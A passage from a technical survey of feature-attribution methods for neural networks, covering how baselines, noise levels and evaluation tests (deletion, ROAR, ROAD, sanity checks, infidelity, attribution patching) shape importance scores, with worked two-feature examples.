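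Although the formulas are similar, the second difference can reverse the ranking of features. At a noise level of 1 in the two-feature example, this variant of SmoothGrad gives about (0.075, 0.3), and Expected Gradients gives about (0.083, 0). The score for x2 falls to about 0 because the baselines lie above the input as often as below it, and the two kinds of comparison cancel. Every feature of a linear model would score 0 for the same reason. Sturmfels and colleagues cut off the noise at the ends of the pixel range, so the cancellation in their images isn't exact, but a baseline centred on the input is still a strange choice for explaining how the model reached its output.

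To compare the baselines, they scored the pixels of 1,000 photographs that the network Inception V4 classified correctly, using 500 samples for each method. They then replaced the highest-scoring pixels with either a mean value or blurred pixels, and tracked how quickly the logit of the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines in both versions of the test. The blurred baseline did as well as those two when the test also blurred the pixels, which suggests that a test can favour a baseline that represents absence in the same way.

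In a second test, Sturmfels and colleagues replaced a box around the heatmap's centre of mass. All the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than a random heatmap, perhaps because most photographs have their subject in the middle. They don't name a best baseline. They tried only one amount of blur and one level of Gaussian noise, and the random baselines may have needed more than 500 samples.

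### Adding a constant to the data

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) introduces a test that changes how the data are represented but not what the model outputs. The test adds a constant, m, to every input and adjusts the model to cancel it. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + c, where w is its list of weights and c is a constant. Replacing c with c − w·m keeps the unit's value the same after the shift, so the rest of the network is unaffected. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the importance scores shouldn't change either, a requirement they call input invariance.

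Suppose we add 4 to x2 throughout the data. The corrected model is min(x1, 1) + 0.3·(x2 − 4), and the input (2, 1) becomes (2, 5). The output is still 1.3, but some of the scores for x2 change:

| Method | Score for x2 before | Score for x2 after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) both times | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline moved to (0, 4) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

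Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 1 in every case, so keeping the baseline at (0, 0) moves x2 from second place to first.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network that reads handwritten digits. One version received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other received the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3 percent accurate. The maps from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation were identical for the two versions, while those from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline changed. SmoothGrad passed the test only when the method it averaged did.

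The natural reply is that the baseline should shift with the data. After the change, an x2 of zero represents what used to be −4, so the score of 1.5 is correct, but for an unintended comparison. This is like converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin and leaving the baseline at 0, which changes it from the freezing point of water to absolute zero. If the baseline moves too, every point on the path shifts by the same amount, and neither the gradients nor the distances change. The digit experiment supports this reply. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was a black image. Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, so the baseline moved from 0 to −1 along with the digits.

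They then broke this version too, by adding a chequered pattern instead of a constant brightness. The shift now differed from pixel to pixel, so the lowest value in the data, a single number for the whole image, could not match it, and the chequers appeared in the heatmap. In a last experiment, they calculated the shift that would make gradient times input produce a heatmap of a cat for one particular digit, limiting the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the heatmaps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with either baseline.

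The reply also covers these cases, because a baseline made by adding the same pattern to a black image would have shifted correctly with the data. The test therefore shows that a rule such as "use zero" or "use the lowest value" is a poor definition of absence, because its meaning depends on the encoding. It doesn't show that Integrated Gradients is unreliable when the user converts the baseline properly. Relying on such rules is risky for anyone who explains a model without knowing how someone else prepared its data. A cat in a heatmap is easy to notice, but as Kindermans and colleagues point out, a similar error in a model of sound or language would be much harder to spot.

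One method, PatternAttribution, passed every version of the test. It derives its reference from how the features vary together with the output across the data, and adding a constant doesn't affect this. Its scores therefore depend on the data set as well as on the model.

### Can a better path make the baseline matter less?

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* measured how much the baseline affects three methods, using ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet photographs. The measure, DiffID, is the network's average confidence as pixels are added in order of importance, minus its average confidence as they are removed in the same order. A higher value is better.

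| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Integrated Gradients' score nearly doubles from the worst baseline to the best. This difference is larger than many of the reported gaps between rival methods, so a comparison that gives every method a zero baseline may partly measure how well each one works with zero. Each method also has a different best baseline, and the blurred copy is the best for one and the worst for another. Researchers would therefore have to fix the path before using such a table to pick a baseline.

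The spectral method changes the path so that the network receives a rough version of the object before the fine detail. It uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the baseline and the input into simple patterns ordered by strength. The strongest patterns usually contain the broad shapes of a photograph, and the weakest contain texture and noise. At the recommended setting, the strongest pattern fades in over the first 40 percent of the path, a pattern half as strong fades in between 30 and 70 percent, and the weakest fade in only after 60 percent.

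This method takes about 16 percent longer than Integrated Gradients, and it gave the best DiffID in seven of nine combinations of data set and network. In a pilot study on text, the method came close to Integrated Gradients only at settings that made the path nearly straight. This makes sense because a sentence has no broad shapes to reveal first.

The baseline can still matter despite the narrow range in the last row of the table, because two quite different heatmaps can have the same DiffID. Changing the baseline also usually changes the total that the scores must add up to, whatever the path. In the two-feature example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) reverses the ranking for every path. The paper lists its reliance on a fixed baseline as a limitation.

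Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight line but average over baselines spread along it, from the original baseline to the input. They prove that this amounts to giving the gradients near the input more weight:

PS_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂F/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα.

The only difference from Integrated Gradients is the extra α, so the calculation takes no more computation. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the line, so ordinary completeness fails. With an original baseline of (0, 0), the two-feature example gives scores of (0.25, 0.15), the same as averaging over the whole range of baselines in the first table. The two agree because each feature's baselines cover the same range and the features don't interact. But an original baseline of (1, 0) gives (0, 0.15), so the choice of baseline can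 still reverse the ranking.

Kamalov and colleagues also prove that the extra weight cuts the variance of each score to a third if the gradient contains independent noise at every point on the line. But the scores shrink too. A feature with a constant slope loses half its score, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58 percent of what it was, so the noise grows by about 15 percent relative to the score. The method therefore makes a ranking less noisy only for features that keep more than 58 percent of their score, which are those that get most of their score late on the path. For a feature that saturates early, like x1, the noise grows relative to the score.

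### Starting from a neutral prediction

Another proposal defines absence by what the model predicts instead of what the input contains. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a prediction that gives every class the same probability as its reference. The method computes a path from the model's actual prediction to this neutral one, then alters the image in small steps so that the model's prediction roughly follows the path. It adds up the gradients along the way to get the scores.

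The route is a Fisher–Rao geodesic, the shortest path under a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Taking the square root of each probability gives a point on a sphere of radius 1, because the squares add up to 1, and the geodesic follows the sphere's surface. For two classes, the halfway point between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.72, 0.28), compared with (0.7, 0.3) on a straight line.

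Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks. One test measured whether the sizes of the scores, and not only their order, match the rise in confidence as pixels are added. FRInGe had the highest average in this test on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for Integrated Gradients. Blur Integrated Gradients did best on the usual tests, which use only the order of the pixels. Those tests also used blurring, which Martino and Tschiatschek suggest may have helped it.

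Many different inputs can produce a neutral prediction, so the prediction alone doesn't determine what the absent features look like. In the two-feature example, both (1, 0) and (0.7, 1) have an output of 1. As baselines, the first gives scores of (0, 0.3) and the second gives (0.3, 0), which rank the features in opposite orders. FRInGe's other settings, which limit the size of each step and keep the image smooth, determine which of the many possible images it produces. The results were sensitive to two of these settings. The altered image may also fail to reach the neutral prediction, in which case the scores explain the difference from the prediction it did reach. Unlike a black baseline, the final image varies between photographs, so a user of FRInGe would have to show each one to report what the comparison was.

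### A system with known equations

Nobody knows the correct scores for a photograph, which makes all these proposals hard to judge. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, avoid part of this problem by studying Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations that began as a simplified model of convection. They trained a network that forecasts the system's state a short time ahead almost perfectly. Because they knew the equations, they could also calculate how the true future state depends on the present one without using the network.

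They put these true derivatives into three formulas: the plain gradient, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with the system's average state as the baseline. This gave each family of methods its own physical reference. At 500 states of the system, the sizes of a method's scores correlated with the matching reference at between 0.86 and 0.99, except for one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. With a reference from another family, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. This strongly supports the pluralist view. Someone who judged gradient times input against the reference for Integrated Gradients would conclude that it had failed, when it had accurately estimated a different physical quantity.

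The study also shows the input-shift problem in a physical system. In the system's raw coordinates, an all-zero baseline is an unstable resting point that the system never visits. Standardising the data by subtracting the mean makes zero the average state, so gradient times input silently switches to a comparison with that state. Higgs and colleagues warn that an average state may not be realistic either, especially when there are many variables.

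The study can't show which baseline is right, because the reference for Integrated Gradients uses the same baseline as the method it checks. Close agreement means that the network has learned the right derivatives along the path from that baseline to the input. The forecasts were most accurate in the stable regions, but the scores agreed least with their references there. Errors grow slowly in those regions, so a network can predict well even if its derivatives are wrong.

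### Choosing the comparison or averaging it away

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, accept any baseline as long as the user reads the scores as explaining the difference from it. They reject the original Integrated Gradients paper's advice to choose a baseline whose output is near zero. Their counterexample is a network that returns the coordinates of a box around each object in an image. It returns boxes even for a black image, and a coordinate of zero marks the edge of the image, so an output near zero would not mean that no object is present.

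This argument is sound, but their case for an all-zero image as the default baseline is weaker. They say that people and models both read an image from its pixel values, which start at zero, but the input-shift test shows that this depends on the encoding. They also want to judge explanations by how closely the scores add up to the change in output. An accurate calculation can pass that check with any baseline, so the check doesn't help in choosing one.

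In some fields the question already contains a baseline, which is the best reason to choose the baseline from the question. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to predict the average global temperature from a map of temperatures. As Higgs and colleagues describe the results, with a baseline of 0°C the scores explain why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and they highlight the tropics and subtropics. With the average of 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, the scores explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlight land and the mid-latitude oceans. A climate scientist studying warming has a clear reason to use the second baseline.

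*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) explains a network that recognises physical activity from an electrocardiogram. The baseline is a recording of the person at rest, because no heart produces a signal of constant zero and cardiologists look for changes from a resting heartbeat. If the resting recording starts at a different point in the heartbeat from the recording being explained, their peaks don't line up, and the mismatch produces scores that have nothing to do with exercise. Getnet and colleagues therefore shift the resting recording by up to one heartbeat to find the best match.

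Supporters of averaging can answer that most photographs have no resting state. Someone who asks why a network labeled a photograph a goldfinch has no particular other picture in mind, and a single arbitrary baseline can hide the importance of part of the bird. Averaging over training images avoids that problem, and it performed well in the comparison by Sturmfels and colleagues. But someone still has to choose which images to average over. A goldfinch's scores should reflect whatever makes it look like a bird if the collection includes all kinds of photographs, but whatever distinguishes it from other small birds if the collection includes only those.

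Averaging scores over baselines can also give zero for a feature that matters in nearly every comparison. If the baselines for x2 run evenly from 0 to 2, its average score at x2 = 1 is zero because the input lies in the middle. That score is correct for explaining why the output differs from the average output, but it is misleading to someone who wants to know whether the model uses x2.

Tuning the baseline to do well on a benchmark is harder to defend. Choosing by the ResNet18 measurements would give a different baseline for each path, regardless of what the user wants to know. When the question already includes a comparison, as in the climate and heart examples, the user should use it as the baseline. For the goldfinch, averaging over a stated collection is a reasonable default, and repeating the calculation with a second collection would show whether the same parts of the bird rank first.

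## Can tests identify the better setting?

Researchers can't directly check which noise level or baseline gives the most accurate scores, because nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary photograph. They use indirect tests instead. They remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure the effect on the prediction, scramble the network's weights and compare the heatmaps from before and after, or plant a feature whose importance they know in advance.

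### A convincing map of the wrong thing

The simplest test is to look at the heatmaps and pick the one that best highlights the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example in which this test picks the wrong map. Sturmfels and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit. For the digit y, the corner's brightness was 255·y/9, which is 85 for a 3 and 255 for a 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99 percent accurate.

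They then compared two maps. The first came from an edge detector with some smoothing, which doesn't use the network at all, and it neatly traced the digit. The second came from Expected Gradients with training images as baselines, and it highlighted the corner. Removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it, as the second map indicated, though most people would prefer the first map.

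Judging by eye assumes that the network has learned what a person would learn, and people often use heatmaps because they doubt this. A setting can also hide a shortcut. The corners of an image of a zero are black, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would give them a score of 0 even if the network recognised zeros by those corners.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces the viewer's opinion with an experiment on the network:

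1. Rank the pixels of an image by their scores.
2. Replace the top few percent with a stand-in, such as black, and record the network's output for the class.
3. Replace the next few percent and record the output again, until no original pixels remain.
4. Average the recorded outputs.

A low average means the output fell quickly, so the ranking put pixels the network needed near the top. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the original pixels in order of importance, so a high average is better. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that inserting the most important pixels is the same as deleting all the others. If both tests use the same stand-in, an insertion test is therefore a deletion test that removes the least important pixels first.

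The stand-in is a baseline under another name, and it can decide the result. In the two-feature example, f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 at (2, 1), the outputs during deletion are:

| Stand-in | x1 deleted first | x2 deleted first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.3, 0.3, 0 (average 0.53) | 1.3, 1.0, 0 (average 0.77) | x1 first |
| (1, 0) | 1.3, 1.3, 1.0 (average 1.20) | 1.3, 1.0, 1.0 (average 1.10) | x2 first |

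Integrated Gradients ranks x1 first with a baseline of (0, 0) and x2 first with a baseline of (1, 0). Each baseline does better on the test that uses it for the replacement values, so the tester's choice of those values determines the result.

The same thing happens with photographs. The most widely used code for these tests replaces deleted pixels with black and inserts pixels into a blurred image. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) tried several baselines for its path method and found that the choice barely changed how the maps looked but significantly changed their test scores. Combining a black baseline with a blurred one gave the best scores, and the test code uses the same two stand-ins. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues from theory and examples that the ranking of attribution methods in these tests depends heavily on the stand-in.

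Deletion and insertion tests can also rank settings differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) scores the patches of a grid laid over the image. As the grid became finer, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Maps that pick out small decisive regions do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it, with an all-black image. That is a good reason to trust the first few steps of a deletion test, but the later steps approach the same black image.

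A method can also optimise for the test directly. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) run the model on many masked copies of an image and search for the regions that best preserve the prediction when a baseline image replaces the rest. In one example, their search raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. Such a method does well because it maximises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Tuning the noise level of SmoothGrad on insertion scores is a weaker version of this search, and it depends on the baseline image in the same way.

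### Retraining on the damaged images

Deletion tests can also mislead because a photograph covered in grey dots looks like nothing in the training data, so the network may fail on it even if the missing pixels didn't matter. Hooker and colleagues address this by retraining. Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), scores the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the new networks are much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels held information that the remaining ones couldn't supply.

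Hooker and colleagues showed what retraining corrects using an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

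The effect is much larger on photographs. A ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent when Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

They ran the benchmark on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs, training five networks for each setting. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients (with a black baseline and 25 steps) all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad also did worse than the random ranking, and for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, averaging 15 noisy maps was worse than using a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of the noisy scores, and VarGrad,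 which takes their variance, did far better than the random ranking on all three collections.

Squaring the scores without averaging lifted the basic methods slightly above random. Squaring would not change a ranking by absolute value, so the benchmark may have ranked pixels by signed score, which puts those with large negative scores last. In that case, the treatment of signs explains part of the basic methods' poor result.

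Sturmfels and colleagues raise a more general objection. Suppose two features are highly correlated and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution ranks the first feature highest. ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the second, and accuracy barely changes, so the correct attribution scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues accept that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone, so they remove pixels at several levels, which helps to detect redundancy. But the test still measures what a new network can learn from the remaining data, not what the original network used.

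### What the shape of the hole gives away

Redundancy can't explain how a ranking derived from the network could do worse than chance. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a likely reason. If the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, a good attribution ranks the object's pixels first, and ROAR paints over them in a single colour. The retrained network can then solve the task from the position of the painted patch. Because its accuracy stays high, the good attribution can score worse than a random ranking, which doesn't leave this clue.

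To measure the leak, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks that marked which pixels an attribution method had selected. With one method's masks, the network reached nearly 80 percent accuracy without seeing any pixel values, compared with 85 percent for a network that saw the full images.

Their repair makes the holes hard to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The weights are 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where several neighbours are missing too, the method solves for all the missing values together. The resulting test is called ROAD, for "remove and debias".

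The new filling changed how SmoothGrad ranked. Rong and colleagues compared four versions of Integrated Gradients: on its own, and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. When they filled the holes with a fixed colour, the SmoothGrad version ranked worst if the most important pixels were removed first and best if the least important were removed first. With the new filling, the SmoothGrad version ranked best and the VarGrad version worst in both removal orders. Across eight methods, the new filling raised the correlation between the rankings from the two orders from −0.01 to 0.61.

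Retraining also became unnecessary. With the new filling, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the removal order. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes. Tests on Food-101, for which Rong and colleagues trained more than 1,000 networks, supported these findings.

This is strong evidence that ROAR's low score for SmoothGrad partly reflects how ROAR fills in removed pixels. It doesn't prove that the new ranking is correct, since two tests that agree can share a bias. The filling is still a choice of baseline, and it shares the blurred baseline's bias against plain areas because it resembles a blurred copy of the image.

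### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) propose a weaker requirement, that a map explaining a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. In their first test, they replace the weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input. In their second, they train a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

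The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a coarser method that weights the outputs of the last convolutional layer by their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which lets only positive values through each ReLU on the backward pass, produced maps that hardly changed even when every weight was random. A simple network with one convolutional layer and random weights may explain why a map can show the object without any learning. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient map traces edges.

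For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores with the originals stayed high. The correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the image remains visible even when the gradient is random. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50 and found a similar difference. For the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and their SmoothGrad versions, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18 for signed scores and between 0.57 and 0.62 for absolute scores. A method that passes the test with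 signed scores could therefore fail it when a user displays absolute values.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using these tests to rank methods. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation did badly in the randomisation test but clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in a deletion test that replaced patches with blurred copies. The similarity measure partly explains this. The structural similarity index (SSIM) multiplies two terms, one of which is close to zero when two maps are uncorrelated. Random noise drawn afresh for each map would therefore score almost perfectly in the randomisation test, and a noisy gradient gets some of the same advantage.

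The order of randomisation matters too. Randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact, and the features they respond to strongly tend to dominate the output even when the weights above are random. Suppose one group of units has outputs ten times as large as those of a second group of the same size. A theorem by Binder and colleagues puts the chance that the weaker group's contribution exceeds a positive contribution from the stronger group at about 3 percent. Features that the lower layers don't respond to can't affect the output, whatever the weights above them. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a network with connections that skip layers, its logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so an accurate map should have stayed similar too. They suggest that randomising from the bottom up could behave differently, because it removes the strongly activated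 features.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, show that test results also depend on the task. They built images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the sanity check. Guided backpropagation passed because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Sturmfels and colleagues produced the opposite result by scattering noise over handwritten digits and making its brightness encode the label. Expected Gradients then gave the same kind of map for an accurate network as for an untrained one.

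Binder and colleagues still accept the principle behind the tests and recommend using them only to pass or fail a method. Even when a method fails, it is necessary to check that randomising the weights changed the network's response to the features in question. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, so the tests can't show which of two noise levels is better if both pass.

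### Infidelity

Papers use words such as "fidelity" for quite different quantities, as Subhash and colleagues found when they compared the mathematical definitions. Yeh and colleagues give a precise version that makes the tester's choice explicit. The tester picks a distribution of changes I to the input, such as replacing a random square of pixels, and uses the scores φ as slopes to predict how much the output falls. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

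infidelity = average of [Σ_i I_i·φ_i − (f(x) − f(x − I))]².

Two different changes to the two-feature example give these errors:

| Slopes used | Move from (2, 1) to (0, 0) | Move from (2, 1) to (1.9, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, (0, 0.3) | 1.0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad at σ = 1, (0.159, 0.3) | 0.47 | 0.0003 |
| Integrated Gradients before the final multiplication, (0.5, 0.3) | 0 | 0.0025 |

Which scores do best depends on the change the test makes to the input. Yeh and colleagues prove in general that each distribution of changes has its own best scores, and that several well-known methods are the best for some distribution. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the plain gradient is best. For a single jump to a baseline, all scores that satisfy completeness are equally good, so the test can't distinguish between them. Slopes of (0.65, 0) also have no error in the middle column,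 although they give x2 no credit.

A distribution that matches the user's question allows a fair comparison of settings. On handwritten digits, with jumps to a noisy baseline, SmoothGrad reduced the plain gradient's infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. When random squares were removed from ImageNet photographs, it reduced the infidelity of gradient times input only from 0.25 to 0.24. SmoothGrad also made the scores more stable in both cases, but Yeh and colleagues and Myana and colleagues warn that stability alone doesn't make a heatmap accurate.

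### Planting the answer

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether people could use the maps. They trained two networks on images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, so that one network relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people saw maps from both networks and said which half each network used. They were right 47 percent of the time with the plain gradient, 50 percent with SmoothGrad, 53 percent with Integrated Gradients, and 88 percent with scores chosen to minimise infidelity when either half changes. Each percentage comes from 32 answers, so the first three methods differ by only one or two answers. The last method had a built-in advantage because its scores were chosen using changes to the same two halves that people had to choose between.

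Other tests with planted features, such as the earlier ones with invented tokens in film reviews and planted patterns in images, need no human judges. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background doesn't help to predict the shape, so a map that highlights the background is wrong. It is less clear that every pixel of the shape should score highly, since a network might tell a triangle from a square by a single corner.

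It is also easier to know where the important features are than how much each one contributed. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses models whose formulas are known, but calculating the correct scores still requires choosing a baseline. For the two-feature example with a baseline of (0, 0), the correct scores would be (1, 0.3), and the plain gradient would fail even though it is exact. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines importance as the change in the prediction when one component is altered. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, so by that definition the correct scores would be (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5), and even complete knowledge of the function doesn't determine which of these answers is right.

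Features with no effect are the exception, because they should score zero under any of these definitions. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tabular data with pure noise features and measures their share of the total importance. Measuring this share is a sound way to reject a setting if the trained model ignores the noise, but a model that has memorised its training data may not. The paper suggests that software could use such data to choose settings automatically.

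### Comparing settings of one method

Most benchmarks compare methods and give each one a single setting. *Playing the network backward* (2026) is more useful here, because it reports one setting of each method chosen for locating objects and another chosen for faithfulness:

| Setting | Highest score falls on the object (higher is better) | Pixel removal test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.556 | 5.91 |
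| SmoothGrad, noise at 15% of the range | 0.789 | 5.17 |
| SmoothGrad, noise at 10% of the range | 0.773 | 5.19 |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 0.635 | 5.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 0.604 | 5.82 |

The benchmark clearly separates SmoothGrad from the plain gradient, but it can't distinguish the two noise levels. The uncertainty interval for the removal score at 15 percent noise runs from 5.02 to 5.31, and the score at 10 percent falls well within it. The setting chosen for faithfulness did marginally worse on this test. The benchmark can't distinguish the two step counts either.

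Removal tests are a poor way to choose the number of steps, because that number affects only how accurately a program computes the scores. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), which applies Integrated Gradients to text, found that the approximation error was a better guide than removal tests. It also found that a baseline of zeros consistently outperformed one made of mask tokens, which stand for hidden words.

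The choice of baseline can produce larger differences. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) replaced the single baseline in IDGI, the variant that divides each step's change by squared gradients, with six baselines weighted by a fitness measure. This improved the deletion score by about 27.9 percent, a statistically significant gain on all seven networks. That consistency is a good reason to try several baselines, but the result still depends on what the deletion test substitutes for the removed pixels.

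### When a test can choose

A test can rule out a setting more easily than it can identify the best one. If a map gives a large score to a feature that the network is known to ignore, the map is wrong whichever question the user is asking. To choose among the remaining settings, the user needs a test that changes the input in the way they care about.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a classifier relies on the side markers in chest X-rays. Its engineers can paint over the markers in a few hundred images, using the surrounding tissue or background, and record how much the output changes. They can then choose the noise level or baseline whose scores best predict those changes. They don't need heatmaps for these images, because they have already measured the markers' effect directly. The chosen setting is useful for the thousands of other images in which nobody has outlined the markers.

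This assumes that the other images resemble the tested ones, and that a setting with a good average works for the image at hand. The SAM study gives reason to doubt the second assumption, since averages over a dataset hid large changes in individual maps. The engineers should look at the spread of the errors and repeat the comparison with a second way of painting over the markers. If a different setting wins, the ranking depends on how the markers were painted over. *Beyond Faithfulness* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) recommends a method with few settings to users who lack the time or expertise for such tuning.

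## Gradient estimates inside language models, checked against direct intervention

Researchers can intervene inside a language model by overwriting the value of one internal part, letting the rest of the model run, and measuring how much the output changes. For a given replacement value, this change is a definite number, so they can score a gradient method by how closely its estimates match the measured changes.

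The parts, or components, are usually attention heads and neurons. An attention head copies information from earlier words to the current one, in proportions that the model computes separately for each text. A neuron is a single number that a layer computes from the information at one word's position, and a layer's neurons together form its MLP block.

### Swapping a value and estimating the swap

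Activation patching needs two prompts. In a common test, the original prompt resembles "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The contrasting prompt has the names the other way round. Let a be a component's value on the original prompt, a′ its value on the contrasting prompt, and M the chosen output, such as the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom". The researcher runs the original prompt, overwrites a with a′ and measures

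effect = M(a′) − M(a).

Attribution patching estimates this effect from the gradient on the original prompt:

estimate = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

A head's value is a list of numbers, so the researcher multiplies each number's change by its derivative and adds up the results. This is gradient times input, except that it uses the change from the original value to a replacement value instead of the input.

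Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron values to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the components at once, using two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass.

The two-feature example, f(x1, x2) = min(x1, 1) + 0.3·x2 at (2, 1), shows how the estimate can fail. If x1 is the component and its replacement value is 0, the output falls from 1.3 to 0.3, so the true effect is −1. The slope at x1 = 2 is 0, so attribution patching gives −2 × 0 = 0. A second-order correction also uses the slope's rate of change at that point, but the function is flat around 2, so the estimate is still 0. The average slope between 2 and 0 is 0.5, which gives the correct effect, −2 × 0.5 = −1.

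Most language models use smooth units, but the gradient estimate can still fail. For example, we can write min(x1, 1) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) and replace the ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation of it, with β = 5. The true effect is still −1, but the gradient estimate is −0.013, and adding the second-order correction only brings it to −0.08.

The estimate also depends on where in the calculation the researcher takes the derivative. If the component is u = min(x1, 1) instead of x1, its value goes from 1 to 0, its slope is 1, and attribution patching gives exactly −1. The intervention is the same in both cases. Kramár and colleagues measure a neuron's value after its activation function because this makes the estimate more accurate without changing the result of activation patching. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that the median error in Pythia-410M, a small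 language model, was 35.2 percent for neurons measured before the activation function and 4.3 percent for neurons measured after it.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to make a shortlist of components, then measure those components exactly. Overestimating a component's importance does little harm because the exact measurement corrects the error. Leaving an important component off the shortlist is more dangerous, and Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of this error.

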